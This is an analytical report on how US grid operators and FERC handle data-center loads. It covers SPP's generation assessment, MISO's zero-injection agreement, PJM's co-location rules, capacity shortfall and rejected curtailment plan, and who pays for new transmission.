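### Why a nearby plant can reduce upgrades

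As in PJM's joint-study example, a plant and a data center close together can need fewer new lines because the data center uses most of the plant's output. This benefit shrinks when the plant's output and the data center's use differ. If a 300 MW data center uses only 50 MW while a nearby 400 MW plant runs at full output, the surrounding lines have to carry the other 350 MW. A grid operator can prevent this by limiting the plant's output to what the data center uses, which is why the faster studies come with restrictions on the plant. The limit does not help when the plant breaks down and the data center has to draw power from the grid.

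In June, FERC asked about plants that serve co-located or "electrically proximate" loads. It gave a load no more than two substations from the plant as an example of electrical proximity, not as a fixed limit. In its order to PJM, FERC called SPP's recent work "innovative and proactive" and counted it among the foundations of a reasonable framework. SPP's process is therefore the closest thing to a model for the other operators.

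### SPP's generation assessment

SPP created its process for customers who want power within months. Each year since 2021, it had received several gigawatts of requests to connect loads over 100 MW. Annual requests peaked at nearly 11 GW in 2022 and fell to about 6 GW in 2024. SPP said the drop could be partly due to its inability to study these requests quickly enough, according to FERC's January order.

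SPP's High Impact Large Load Generation Assessment, in force since January 15, 2026, is optional and separate from its ordinary process, in which engineers study new power plants as a group in two phases and developers decide after each phase whether to continue. Under the assessment, SPP accepts applications at any time and studies them one after another. It has 15 days to check an application and, once the developer has corrected any errors, 90 days to complete the study. It then issues the results with a draft connection agreement, which the parties have 45 days to negotiate. With time for corrections and signatures, the procedure should take a little over six months. If a project ahead in line withdraws or changes, a new study could add three months.

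The plant must connect no more than two substations away from the data center, or one if it connects to a 765-kilovolt line. One plant can serve several large loads if the whole arrangement involves no more than five substations.

SPP also limits the plant's accredited capacity, which is the amount SPP counts on from it when demand is high. The limit is the data center's requested load multiplied by 125%, or by 110% plus the region's planning reserve margin, whichever is higher. The reserve margin is the spare capacity that suppliers must hold above expected peak demand. If that margin were 20%, for example, the multiplier would be 130%, and a 300 MW data center could have a plant with 390 MW of accredited capacity. A wind or solar farm could have a much higher nameplate rating, because SPP accredits only part of it.

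To apply, a developer must control the site and show progress, such as a signed contract or an application for a land use permit. The plant must start operating within five years of the study agreement. The developer pays a $20,000 fee, a study deposit of $250,000 or $500,000, and security of $8,000 for each megawatt the plant may send out. For a 390 MW plant, these three payments total about $3.4 million. The fee and the security are double those in SPP's ordinary process, but the security per megawatt is about a quarter of the entry charge in MISO's draft for its parallel study.

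#### The restricted service

The plant receives what SPP calls Load Limited Resource Interconnection Service. In each hour, SPP's market may not call on the plant for more than the data center's forecast demand. If the forecast for 3 a.m. is 180 MW, a 390 MW plant is limited to 180 MW, even when prices elsewhere are high. SPP's reliability staff can lift the limit in an emergency.

The connection agreement ends automatically five years after the plant starts operating. An owner who wants to stay connected has to apply through the ordinary process, and the plant could then need upgrades that the first study did not cover. A gas plant usually runs for decades, so a careful developer would probably apply long before the five years are up, and a lender would want to know what happens if the ordinary connection is not approved in time.

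The agreement also does not include the right to deliver power to the data center. The developer can seek short-term or non-firm transmission service if the grid has room, but long-term network service requires an ordinary connection for the plant. SPP has in effect shortened the wait for a temporary connection, while the permanent one still depends on the main queue.

### MISO's zero-injection agreement

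MISO's proposal, the Zero Injection Generator Interconnection Agreement, is narrower. Slides from NASUCA (2026), the national association of state utility consumer advocates, describe it as a faster route for co-located plants that do not send power onto the transmission system. MISO had planned to file it around July 31 but filed it on August 18, as a partial response to FERC's June order. It had been working on the idea with its members before the order.

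MISO would take 90 days to review a project that has little or no effect on the transmission system. The plant and the large load would connect at the same substation and voltage. According to Utility Dive, the plant's nameplate capacity could not exceed the load it serves. The plant could not require network upgrades beyond the substation, except for protection equipment at an adjacent one.

In exchange for the faster review, a developer could not sell the plant's surplus power to the rest of the region when the data center uses less than expected. Data centers often fill up over several years, so a 300 MW plant might run far below its capacity at first. The size limit would also rule out a spare unit. A 300 MW data center could have three 100 MW generators but not a fourth, so it would need 100 MW from the grid or its own backup equipment whenever one was out for repairs.

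These terms suit gas plants better than wind or solar farms. A 300 MW wind farm would often produce much less than a 300 MW data center needs, and under the proposal its owner could not build a larger one to compensate. In an opinion piece for RTO Insider, the Clean Grid Alliance, which promotes renewable energy in the Midwest, called the proposal workable but too narrow.

Google supported the proposal as a "step forward" but asked MISO to also allow a plant and a load connected by two substations, a layout Google expects to be common in "energy parks". SPP already permits something similar. The change would let more projects qualify, but engineers would also have to check the lines between the substations, making it harder to finish the review in 90 days.

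We could not confirm whether FERC has ruled on the agreement. The usual 60-day notice period ended on October 17, though FERC can extend its review by asking the applicant for more information. A developer should treat the agreement as a proposal until an order appears.

### PJM's rules for plants that share a connection

The co-location rules that FERC ordered for PJM in December 2025 apply to both existing and planned plants. A co-location arrangement requires terms for the power plant's own connection as well as transmission services for the co-located customer.

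The developer of a new plant may request a grid connection smaller than the plant's full capability. For example, a 1,000 MW plant that will always supply at least 900 MW to its data center could request the right to send only 100 MW to the grid. PJM would study the effect of that 100 MW, and the connection might require few or no grid upgrades. The plant would need controls to keep the power it sends to the grid within that limit. If the data center later closed, the owner could not sell the other 900 MW in PJM's market without a larger connection.

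An existing plant raises a different problem because other customers already rely on it. If a 1,000 MW nuclear plant begins supplying 600 MW to a new data center next door, plants farther away have to replace that power. Lines that were adequate when the nuclear plant served the area may then overload. FERC bars the owner from withdrawing the capacity until any upgrades needed to handle the change are in service. A single slow transmission project could therefore delay the deal for years, even though the plant is already running.

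Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* advises developers to choose a service, engineering design and cost model early. The firm says the order makes it harder for large loads to avoid transmission costs by connecting behind a power plant. FERC has ordered the rules for generators, but it is unconfirmed whether it has accepted PJM's final tariff text for them.

| | SPP generation assessment | MISO zero-injection agreement | PJM co-location rules |
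|---|---|---|---|
| Where the load and plant connect | Within two substations of each other, or one at 765 kilovolts | Same substation and voltage | Load on the plant's side of its grid connection |
| Largest plant | Accredited capacity of at least 125% of the load, depending on the reserve margin | Nameplate capacity equal to the load | No limit confirmed |
| Study time | 90 days | 90 days | Not confirmed |
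| Limit on output to the grid | Data center's hourly forecast demand, except in emergencies | No injection | The amount the developer requests |
| Duration | Five years from the start of operation | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Status on December 6, 2026 | In force since January 15, 2026 | Proposed; FERC ruling not confirmed | Ordered by FERC; final tariff text not confirmed |

### Projects so far

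There is very little public evidence of plants using these routes. The Clean Grid Alliance wrote that three facilities in the southern part of MISO's region already have zero-injection arrangements. Their sizes and dates are unconfirmed, and they cannot have used the agreement MISO proposed in August unless FERC has since approved it.

No project is confirmed to have signed an agreement under SPP's assessment. A developer who applied on the first day could have finished the procedure by about the end of July, so some agreements may have been signed but not announced. No plant is confirmed to be using PJM's new rules either.

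### The objection from the queue

Developers who serve the whole region wait in the ordinary queue, while a plant with a data center customer gets a study in 90 days. The groups of projects waiting in MISO total about 125 GW of generation and storage (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*). The Sierra Club, the Natural Resources Defense Council and other organizations told FERC that plants with zero-injection agreements would "perpetually gain an unfair advantage" over projects in MISO's ordinary study.

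If a plant connects quickly and uses the last spare capacity on an area's power lines, the next plant in the queue may have to pay for an upgrade it would otherwise have avoided. The new study could also slow the old one if the same engineers work on both.

SPP tried to design its process to address both points. A plant in the generation assessment does not move ahead of projects in the ordinary queue. SPP leaves the plant out of the ordinary studies until it has updated its planning models, so the plant cannot raise costs or trigger new studies for projects already waiting. Outside consultants do most of the work, and the developer's deposit pays for them. SPP's market monitor supported the filing, as did the Solar Energy Industries Association, whose members also develop projects for the ordinary queue.

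This protects current applicants better than future ones. Once SPP updates its models, it treats the new plant like any existing generator, and later applicants have to account for it. The restriction on output should keep the effect small, since most of the plant's power stays near the data center. But after five years the owner may seek an unrestricted connection for a plant that is already built and has a paying customer, while other developers in the same group of applicants could still be trying to finance theirs.

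The plants covered by MISO's proposal would send no power to the grid and need almost no new transmission, so they would take up little of the grid capacity that other projects are waiting for. A group of utilities including Ameren and AES Indiana told FERC that the proposal has safeguards against disrupting the current process. Advanced Energy United, a clean energy trade group, argued that the proposal would relieve the backlog by removing projects that do not need a full study. FERC also approved a plan on November 20 to clear MISO's older queue groups, which should help the developers left in them, though it does not give them the 90-day review.

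### Whether the wider grid could run short

The environmental groups also warned that MISO's proposal could cause "otherwise preventable reliability shortfalls" and shift costs to existing customers. This could happen, for example, if a cold spell disabled some of the plants serving data centers and those data centers all turned to the grid when it had the least power to spare. MISO's size limit leaves no spare generation at the site to cover a plant failure. SPP allows a larger plant so that the supplier can meet its reserve requirement once the data center has long-term firm service.

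Commissioner Rosner argued the opposite for SPP in a concurrence with FERC's January order, writing that customers who bring their own new generation can connect quickly without raising costs or threatening reliability for others. This is convincing if the data center would have come anyway, because a region with a new load and a new plant is better supplied than one with only the load. It is less convincing if the developer would have built the same plant to serve everyone, or if the promise of a fast connection attracts a data center that would otherwise have gone to another region.

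Rosner's argument does not apply to an existing plant, because a deal with a data center adds demand but no generation. PJM's rule on withdrawing capacity ensures that the lines can handle the change, but it does not require anyone to replace the plant's output. PJM could therefore complete every upgrade and still have less power for its other customers.

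## Whether there will be enough generation

Connecting data centers faster can prolong a power shortage. Suppose a region has just enough power plants to meet its demand reliably, and developers want to add 3 GW of data centers. If the data centers take three years to connect and the plants to supply them take six, the region runs short for three years. Cutting the connection time to one year extends the shortage to five years. Only more generation, or data centers that stop drawing power when supplies are tight, would then shorten it.

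FERC's June orders dealt mainly with transmission service, so FERC asked each operator for a separate report on generation within 30 days. The report had to describe the operator's plans to secure enough power for new large loads and to add power plants faster, and give a date for each expected filing. FERC could not tell the operators to build plants, because the operators own none and many states decide what their utilities build. The short deadline was probably realistic because the operators only had to describe work they had already begun.

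### What the six operators reported in July

All six operators told FERC that their existing markets and planning were adequate in the near term, according to *Summary of ISO/RTO Informational Reports on Resource Adequacy for Large Loads* (Runge and Czepiel, 2026). The longer-term outlook differs considerably between regions.

**CAISO** has a surplus now, but California expects demand on CAISO's grid to grow by 15 GW by 2035, which would require more than 74 GW of additional installed capacity. State regulators have ordered suppliers to obtain 24.8 GW between 2021 and 2032.

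**SPP** reported a 17.1% reserve margin for summer 2026 in the eastern part of its system, about 5.8 GW more accredited capacity than it needed. All 65 suppliers responsible for meeting demand there had enough.

**MISO** cited a June survey that projects enough capacity for the next five years, even with demand growing 3.1% to 5.1% a year. The states in its region are mainly responsible for resource adequacy.

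**NYISO** was less confident. Its preliminary results show that New York State could fall below its reliability standard in 2033 and be more than 1,800 MW short by 2036. New York City could have problems from 2031. The reforms NYISO plans to file in March 2027 may make large loads responsible for shortages they cause.

**ISO New England** has healthy reserves but outlined one of the strictest policies. New large loads would have to supply their own new generation or accept curtailment, and the region's capacity market would not buy power plant capacity for them.

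**PJM** announced two filings for the summer, one to buy additional capacity and one to decide whose power to cut if capacity still fell short. Its statement that existing markets were adequate is hard to reconcile with its auction results.

### PJM's shortage and the market monitor's complaint

PJM holds auctions to buy capacity, a commitment from power plants and other resources to be available when the region needs them. It aims to buy enough that it has to cut customers' power because of a shortage no more than about once in ten years. The auction for the year beginning in June 2027 fell 6,600 MW short of that target, according to Certrec. In an August letter to state legislators, PJM (2026) put the shortfall for the year after that at about 6,800 MW.

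FERC Chairman Laura Swett said PJM's latest capacity auction results compounded "alarm bells" (Howland, *PJM capacity auction results compound 'alarm bells'*, 2026). The PJM region was already under some strain in 2026. On September 1, at PJM's request, the Energy Department issued an emergency order that let PJM run specified power plants and, as a last resort, call on backup generators (Department of Energy, *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)*, 2026).

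On November 25, 2025, PJM's independent market monitor asked FERC to establish that PJM could refuse large loads it could not serve reliably. The monitor wanted these loads to wait until the region could supply them.

RTO Insider reported PJM's objection that the complaint amounted to a request for a declaratory ruling, and that such a ruling would limit the options PJM was still discussing with its members and in the federal rulemaking. FERC denied the complaint in March 2026, so PJM had to look for a way to manage the shortage without a confirmed right to turn customers away.

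The monitor's approach would have protected existing customers, but data centers could not have used PJM's spare off-peak power while they waited.

### How PJM's curtailment plan would have worked

PJM decided to let data centers connect but to cut power first to those that had not brought new supply, an arrangement it called Interim Resource Adequacy Service. In the spring, PJM and its members had considered 11 designs for such a service and 13 for the capacity purchase, according to PJM's *Informational Report on Stakeholder Processes Addressing Resource Adequacy for New Large Loads* (2026).

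The most detailed public description of PJM's plan is its *CIFP Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026), dated July 27. PJM filed the plan with FERC on August 13, so some filed terms may differ from those below.

#### Who was covered

The plan covered sites with a peak demand of 50 MW or more, counting all their grid connections within a one-mile radius. It applied only to demand not in service by June 1, 2027. If a 30 MW site grew to 60 MW, the additional 30 MW would count as new.

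Every large load, including those already operating, would have to appear in a central registry. The registry would list each site's location, size, growth schedule, backup generators and any new capacity obtained for it. PJM reported that all its stakeholder groups supported a registry.

#### What counted as new capacity

A data center could avoid the service if its supplier obtained enough new capacity for it. That capacity could come from a new power plant, an expansion of an existing one, or a replacement that took over the grid rights of a plant that had closed or announced its closure by April 10, 2026. New commitments from other customers to reduce their demand could also count.

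Keeping an old plant open past its retirement date would not count. That makes sense if the aim is to add capacity, but during a shortage the old plant can help as much as a new one of the same size and reliability.

The new capacity could be far from the data center. A plant in Illinois could cover a site in Virginia, because PJM buys capacity and plans transmission for the whole region. The plant would have to offer its capacity in PJM's auctions for ten years and accept the auction price, though this duty could end early if PJM went three years in a row without needing the curtailment service.

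A data center with a signed contract would not be fully protected until the plant was running. Until then, PJM could still cut its power, but might first cut sites that had arranged no new capacity. Once the plant was in service, the data center would stay protected even if the plant failed during an emergency. The plant's owner would face the usual penalties instead.

#### When curtailment would come

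PJM would have called on these customers to reduce their load after cutting non-firm transmission service but before using its pre-emergency program. Utilities would have had ten minutes to complete each reduction. A data center could have kept running on backup generators if its permits allowed, as long as it stopped drawing power from the grid.

PJM would have assigned each utility area a number of megawatts to cut, and the utility would have worked with the state to choose the customers.

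Suppose PJM is 6,000 MW short for the year, and new large loads without their own capacity total 9,000 MW. PJM would need to make only two-thirds of that demand subject to curtailment. An area with five 300 MW data centers without their own capacity, or 1,500 MW in total, would be responsible for cutting up to 1,000 MW. If PJM needed to cut only 3,000 MW across the region one afternoon, that area's share would be 500 MW. The utility could cut each site by 100 MW or divide the cut some other way.

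Customers would have received a credit for each reduction, at half the rate PJM uses in more severe emergencies. Other customers in the area would have paid for the credits because, PJM reasoned, they benefited when the data centers cut back first. But they would in effect have been paying new customers to relieve a shortage that those new customers had helped cause.

Starting with the auction for 2029/2030, the plan would also have excluded new large loads that lacked their own supply when PJM calculated how much capacity to buy, according to PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026). Those loads would then have had less effect on the capacity prices that everyone pays. Firm power would no longer have been "automatic" for developers, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation*.

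### FERC's October order

On October 9, 2026, FERC rejected most of the plan, including the interim service and the rules on bringing new capacity. Howland reported that FERC said the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory.

PJM had tried to avoid the jurisdictional problem by assigning megawatts to utility areas and letting utilities and states choose the customers. But a federal tariff would still have required utilities to run a curtailment program for a particular group of retail customers, whose terms of service the states normally set. The federal rules would also have set the rate of the credit and determined which customers qualified for an exemption.

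The plan might discriminate in one way by treating identical data centers differently based on when they opened, though FERC's detailed reasoning on this point is unconfirmed. For example, suppose two 300 MW data centers stand next to each other, one opened in May 2027 and the other in July, and neither has brought new capacity. Both would put the same strain on the grid during a shortage, but only the second would be subject to the new service. PJM could answer that the second site arrived when the region was already short. The first may have done so too, since PJM's capacity for 2027/2028 had also fallen below its target.

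FERC accepted two small parts of the plan, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026). One was probably the registry, since Breslin's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* (2026) reported that PJM would change how it tracks and manages very large users even though FERC had blocked the most controversial proposals. It is not confirmed what the other part was or whether the commissioners differed.

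The order largely left states to decide whether data centers should lose power first in a shortage, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). A state could require large customers to accept curtailment as a condition of retail service. But PJM's states share one pool of generation, so if Pennsylvania requires its data centers to shut down during shortages and Virginia does not, Virginia's customers benefit from the power that Pennsylvania's data centers give up. Each state therefore has a reason to wait for the others, especially if it wants to attract data centers.

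It is unconfirmed whether PJM has filed a new version of the curtailment plan. Its November proposal includes services for flexible loads, but these would be voluntary. If too few customers choose them, PJM would still have to rely on its existing emergency measures, the last of which is cutting power to ordinary customers.

### PJM's emergency purchase of capacity

PJM's other summer filing was meant to reduce the shortage itself. On July 31 it proposed a special purchase, the Reliability Backstop Procurement, that would offer new resources contracts of up to 15 years. Regular auctions pay for capacity only one year at a time. Developers can borrow more easily when their income is guaranteed for years than when they have to guess future auction prices.

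The original target was 6,831 MW and the price ceiling was $555 per megawatt-day, according to the American Public Power Association. If PJM bought the full amount at that price, the contracts would cost about $1.4 billion a year, or nearly $21 billion over 15 years. PJM would reduce the target if large loads or states arranged some of the supply themselves.

PJM's board proposed to divide the cost among utility areas according to how much each expected its demand to grow between the summers of 2026 and 2028, and to keep each area's share fixed for 15 years (PJM 2026). Suppose an area accounts for 10% of the expected growth, mostly from planned data centers, and half of those projects are later canceled. Suppliers in the area would still owe 10% of the contract costs and would have to recover the money from fewer customers. PJM also has no authority to charge individual data centers for retail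 service, so households could pay part of the bill unless the state prevented it.

FERC approved only part of the proposal in late September and raised concerns about the division of costs. PJM had planned to accept offers from September 30 to October 21 but delayed the purchase, according to *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (Howland, 2026).

By early November, PJM had a revised plan that could be much smaller. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that the plan might buy as little as 630 MW because utilities had lowered their large-load forecasts, Howland reported. The consulting firm ICF said the revisions reduced the risks for utilities. There is no confirmation that FERC has approved the revised plan.

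A smaller purchase would save customers money if the lower forecasts prove right. At the July price ceiling, 630 MW would cost about $128 million a year. But if the canceled or delayed data centers are revived, PJM could again be several thousand megawatts short, with less time to build generation.

PJM is also considering more lasting changes to its market. It could require suppliers to cover most of their customers' demand with long-term contracts. It could also let areas within PJM choose different levels of reliability, or pay generators less through capacity auctions and more for the energy and reserves they provide. PJM expects to file a proposal in 2027, too late to do much about a shortage that begins that year.

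### Fast tracks for new power plants

Three operators have created temporary fast tracks for power plants that can relieve shortages. These fast tracks are for plants that serve the wider region, unlike the processes for plants beside data centers.

| Fast track | Main limits | Results so far | Status on December 6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM Expedited Interconnection Track | Ten applications a year for two years; at least 250 MW each; operating within three years | None confirmed | In force since July 31, 2026 |
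| MISO Expedited Resource Addition Study | One-time program; agreement in about 90 days | 40 projects totaling 19 GW had finished by July 2026 | Accepted July 21, 2025 |
| SPP Expedited Resource Adequacy Study | One-time program for needs through 2030 | 36 active requests totaling about 13.3 GW in July 2026; first agreements expected in September | Accepted July 21, 2025 |

FERC accepted PJM's fast track because it would bring a limited number of large resources onto the system quickly, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves PJM’s Tariff Revisions for an Expedited Interconnection Track* (2026). Twenty plants of the minimum size would add 5 GW, less than the 6.8 GW shortfall PJM reported in August, but larger plants could close the gap.

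The timing is a bigger problem. PJM requires a plant to be able to start within three years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for 'shovel-ready' power projects*). A plant that applied in August 2026 could therefore meet the requirement and not open until August 2029, more than a year after the start of the 2028/2029 period when PJM expects to be short of generation.

PJM has other ways to add generation faster. FERC has allowed the owners of retiring plants to transfer their grid rights to replacements, which can avoid a long wait for a new connection. PJM is also examining whether some plants could start operating before it finishes all their studies.

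MISO's program has produced more results. When MISO proposed the fast track in 2025, it warned that it could be 4.7 GW short by 2028. The projects that have finished the process total about four times that amount. But some may never open, and MISO usually can't count on a plant's full rated capacity in the hours of greatest need. The total is also smaller than the 26.4 GW of large loads that prompted the urgent transmission projects in MISO's 2026 plan.

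These programs mainly shorten the studies, so the best measure of their success will be how many plants are running by 2028 or 2029, and it is too early to know that number.

### Should data centers have to bring their own supply?

The argument for the requirement is that a household that has used the same amount of electricity for years should not face a greater risk of blackouts because a data center opened nearby. PJM's board made this argument in its July 31 letter, writing that large loads without sufficient supply "should not impair the reliability of existing customers" (PJM 2026). Some technology companies have accepted a similar principle in the Trump administration's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which commits them to build, bring or buy the generation they need.

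When PJM is short of generation, its auction price rises for old and new plants alike. Customers pay much more for plants that already exist, and only some of the money encourages new construction. Ascend Analytics' *PJM's Big Experiment is About to Begin* argues for directing money specifically to new sources, through state purchases or direct contracts between suppliers and developers. If a data center signs such a contract, its owner pays more of the new plant's cost and existing customers pay less.

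As with SPP's plants beside data centers, the benefit is smaller if the developer would have built the plant anyway. PJM's proposed rules tested whether a plant was new to its auctions, but not whether the developer built it because of the data center's money.

Another objection is that a strict requirement would leave a finished data center idle if its power plant took longer to build. PJM's plan largely avoided this by letting the data center open before the plant was finished and accept curtailment, so the two parts of the plan depended on each other. Without the power to curtail, PJM has no obvious way to enforce the requirement except by refusing service, the approach FERC declined to establish in March.

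The requirement could also favor the largest companies. Google or Microsoft can contract for an entire power plant, while a smaller developer may need only a fifth of one and have weaker credit. PJM tried to help by letting several data centers share a portfolio of plants. Small developers would still need someone to organize the portfolio, and they might pay more for it.

On balance, there is a strong case for making the customers who need new generation pay for it, but a weaker one for requiring each data center to have its own matching plant. A shared grid can usually meet the same demand with fewer plants than would be needed to supply each customer separately. States can use retail rates to charge these customers for new generation without requiring matching plants.

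FERC will probably have to consider the question again soon. Some operators included bring-your-own-capacity rules in their November filings, Howland reported, and all those filings are still proposals. ISO New England's approach may be easier to defend than PJM's because ISO New England plans to follow SPP's model, in which suppliers request interruptible service for themselves. But if large loads have no realistic alternative to that service, opponents could argue that it is another federal curtailment rule for retail customers.

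## Who pays for the new transmission

Data centers need new power lines as well as new power plants, and other customers often help pay for the lines. In June 2026, FERC proposed that whoever supplies a data center should guarantee a minimum payment toward the cost of the grid. This would protect other customers if the data center used less power than planned, but it might not protect them if the new line itself was expensive. Consumer advocates in PJM have challenged FERC's order on that ground.

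### How an upgrade reaches other customers' bills

Each year, a transmission owner calculates how much it needs to maintain its lines, pay taxes, recover its original investment and give investors a return. This total is its transmission revenue requirement. The utilities and retailers that supply customers in the owner's area, or zone, each pay a share roughly in proportion to their customers' peak demand, then recover the money through retail bills.

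Suppose existing customers in a zone have a peak demand of 3,000 MW and the transmission owner needs $300 million a year, or $100,000 per megawatt. The owner builds a $200 million line for a 300 MW data center, which adds $30 million a year to its revenue requirement. If the data center uses all 300 MW, the $330 million is spread over 3,300 MW. The rate is still $100,000 per megawatt, so existing customers don't pay more.

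But if the data center uses only half the power it forecast, the zone spreads the same $330 million over 3,150 MW, and the rate rises to about $104,800 per MW. The data center's supplier pays $15.7 million. Everyone else pays $314.3 million, $14.3 million a year more than before, for a line they did not need. If the data center never opens, they pay the full $30 million.

Even a successful project can raise bills temporarily. Americans for a Clean Energy Grid (2026), a group that promotes transmission, points out that the cost of a line may enter rates before a large load reaches its expected demand. If a data center took four years to fill its buildings, other customers would pay part of its share until then.

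Large regional projects can also shift costs between states. PJM's tariff assigns each zone a share of the cost of these projects, and PJM collects the money from suppliers on behalf of the transmission owners (PJM, 2026). A household in Maryland can therefore help pay for a line needed mainly because of data centers in Virginia.

Customers in seven PJM states paid $4.4 billion in one year for transmission upgrades tied to data centers, according to a Union of Concerned Scientists estimate in Energy Central's *PJM customers paid $4.4B last year for data center transmission upgrade*. Nearly half the costs were in Virginia. The total includes what the data centers themselves paid, so other customers paid less than $4.4 billion.

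### The remedy FERC proposed

The public database that FERC suggested for PJM would show how much large load is proposed in each zone, the network upgrades required for each request, and their estimated costs. PJM already lists the costs of transmission projects and notes when load growth is a project's main reason, but it does not identify which projects are needed for large loads. The chair of Iowa's utility commission told FERC that states must be able to see what caused a cost before they can charge it to the customer responsible. The database would cover upgrades from utilities' local plans, since regional projects already go through a more open process.

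Under FERC's proposed cost recovery agreement, the company that takes transmission service for the data center would guarantee a minimum contribution toward the transmission owner's revenue requirement. FERC suggested basing the amount on the megawatts requested, but said other methods might be reasonable, including ones that allow for a data center's gradual growth. The company would post enough security to cover what it owes, and could count any that the data center had already posted under a retail contract.

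In the example, the supplier might guarantee payment for 300 MW at $100,000 per MW, or $30 million a year. If the data center used 150 MW, its ordinary charges would come to $15 million, and the supplier would owe another $15 million for the shortfall. The owner would subtract this payment from its revenue requirement, leaving $315 million to spread over 3,150 MW of demand. The rate would return to $100,000 per MW, and other customers would pay no more than before.

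The shortfall payment protects other customers only if the owner subtracts it from what it charges the zone. If the owner kept the payment and still charged the zone $330 million, it would collect $15 million too much. FERC expects owners to credit the payments properly and suggested that they show how in a separate worksheet in their annual rate filings.

Some states already require large customers to make minimum payments through their retail rates. These payments protect other customers of the same utility, but a neighboring cooperative or city utility may pay for the same transmission lines and receive none of the money. Buckeye, an Ohio power cooperative, raised this problem with FERC. Kansas regulators added that the state's minimum payments cannot protect customers from the cost of regional lines planned for data centers that never arrive.

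### How a guarantee differs from charging for the line

Regulators could instead make the data center pay for the $200 million line directly, which would keep the cost out of the rates that everyone shares. The data center would also pay the ordinary charge for using the existing grid, so when it was in full use, other customers' share of the original $300 million would fall to about $273 million. If the data center later closed, other customers would lose that reduction but still would not pay for the line.

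Under FERC's approach, the line's cost stays in shared rates, and the guarantee covers only a certain amount of revenue. That is enough to keep other customers' bills from rising in the example because the new line costs the same per megawatt as the rest of the grid. A line costing twice as much would raise other customers' bills by about $27 million a year even if the data center used every megawatt it had requested.

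It is unclear whether the guarantee would cover that extra cost. FERC wrote that the minimum contribution should be "commensurate with the costs incurred", including the cost of network upgrades, which suggests that it would. But FERC also proposed to base the amount on megawatts. If the supplier pays only the ordinary rate per megawatt, other customers would still pay the extra cost.

The two methods can also be combined. The law firm Van Ness Feldman describes the minimum contribution as an addition to the upgrades a customer pays for directly, because a large load also relies on the rest of the grid. A direct charge clearly suits a substation that serves only one data center. A network upgrade is harder to assign because it may also prevent outages elsewhere or carry power from a new plant. Such benefits justify sharing some of the cost, but not all of it if nobody else would have needed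 the upgrade for years.

Some utilities already have to charge data centers directly. Dominion, which serves the main data center cluster in northern Virginia, was ordered to assign some transmission costs to data centers, according to Utility Dive's news collection *Transmission*.

### Why transmission owners control these terms

Under a settlement that FERC (2024) describes, PJM's transmission owners kept the right to propose changes to rate design and cost recovery, while PJM received the exclusive right to file changes to the tariff's general terms and conditions. PARSEC (2026), a committee of state agencies in the PJM region, noted in a June filing that the owners also hold the filing rights over cost allocation. PJM can therefore propose a new way to study data centers, but the owners decide whether to propose changes to how transmission costs are allocated.

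State regulators have no such right in PJM. In July, OPSI (2026), the organization of PJM's state regulators, asked FERC for a rule requiring PJM or the transmission owners to file any cost allocation reform that the states agree on.

This arrangement matters because the owners' interests differ from their customers'. Owners earn a return on the lines they build and can usually recover the cost regardless of which customers pay. Jefferies analysts wrote in August that Exelon, FirstEnergy and PPL, which all own transmission in PJM, were "materially increasing" their transmission investment, partly because of data centers, Utility Dive reported. The owners have some reason to protect households, because the state regulators who set their retail rates can act against their interests.

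### What the owners have filed

PJM's transmission owners planned to file a cost recovery agreement on November 16, but it is unconfirmed whether they did, or what minimum payments, contract lengths, collateral and exit fees they proposed. According to FERC, they were also considering in the summer whether the order on publishing costs required them to change their local planning procedures.

The amounts are also unconfirmed in MISO, New England and New York. ISO New England said its proposal would avoid shifting costs to consumers, according to Headwaters Wire.

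Agreements that utilities filed before November give a better idea of the likely terms. In March 2026, FERC approved five agreements between data center developers and Commonwealth Edison (ComEd), an Exelon utility in northern Illinois. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) says that such agreements generally commit the developer to providing the utility with a certain amount of revenue. The developer must make a payment if it falls short and pay a fee if it terminates early. The developer's security covers the expected cost of serving the site over an initial term that is often 10 years.

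If the 300 MW data center in the example had to secure 10 years of its $30 million annual contribution, it would need $300 million in collateral, 1.5 times the cost of building the line. Other customers would still carry some risk, because the cost of a transmission line stays in rates for decades. If the data center closed in year 11, they would pay the remaining cost.

Public Citizen's *FERC Undermines Trump’s Useless Big Tech Ratepayer Pledge* argues that the ComEd agreements give consumers no guaranteed protection. This seems too strong because the contracts include committed revenue and collateral, though they protect consumers only up to the amount committed. According to Orrick, FERC Commissioner Judy Chang raised a narrower concern, warning that agreements negotiated one at a time may not be enough to prevent unfair cost shifts.

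In MISO, American Transmission Company (ATC), which owns the grid in eastern and central Wisconsin, proposed agreements with its affiliate Wisconsin Electric to serve a Microsoft data center campus. The agreements include a minimum transmission charge and an early termination fee.

| Agreement | Minimum payment | Length | Collateral | Exit fee | Status on December 6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
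| FERC's suggested agreement for PJM | Based on megawatts requested | Not specified | Enough to cover the guaranteed payments | Not specified | Preliminary finding; not in force |
| ComEd and five developers | Committed revenue, with shortfall payments | Initial term often 10 years | Expected cost of service over the initial term | Yes; amount not confirmed | Accepted March 2026; ComEd has since asked to cancel its agreement with PowerHouse Hillwood |
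| ATC and Wisconsin Electric | Yes; amount not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Yes; amount not confirmed | Proposed; FERC ruling not confirmed |
| PJM transmission owners' standard agreement | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Planned for November 16; filing not confirmed |

Outside the six regions, FERC has approved Duke's transmission rules for large loads despite concerns about cost shifting, according to Utility Dive.

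### The consumer advocates' challenge

On July 17, consumer advocates told FERC that its PJM order would not stop households from paying for transmission for data centers. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* that the advocates came from five states. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel led the filing and named offices in Ohio, Delaware and Illinois as partners.

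Their main objection is that FERC did not change PJM's cost allocation rules. In *OPC asks federal regulators to expand and clarify ‘show cause’ order*, the Maryland Office of People’s Counsel gives the example of a data center that adds 200 MW to peak demand and needs $232 million of new transmission. The transmission owner would have to collect $36 million for these upgrades in the first year. Under PJM's rules, customers other than the data center would pay $15 million of that, or 42%.

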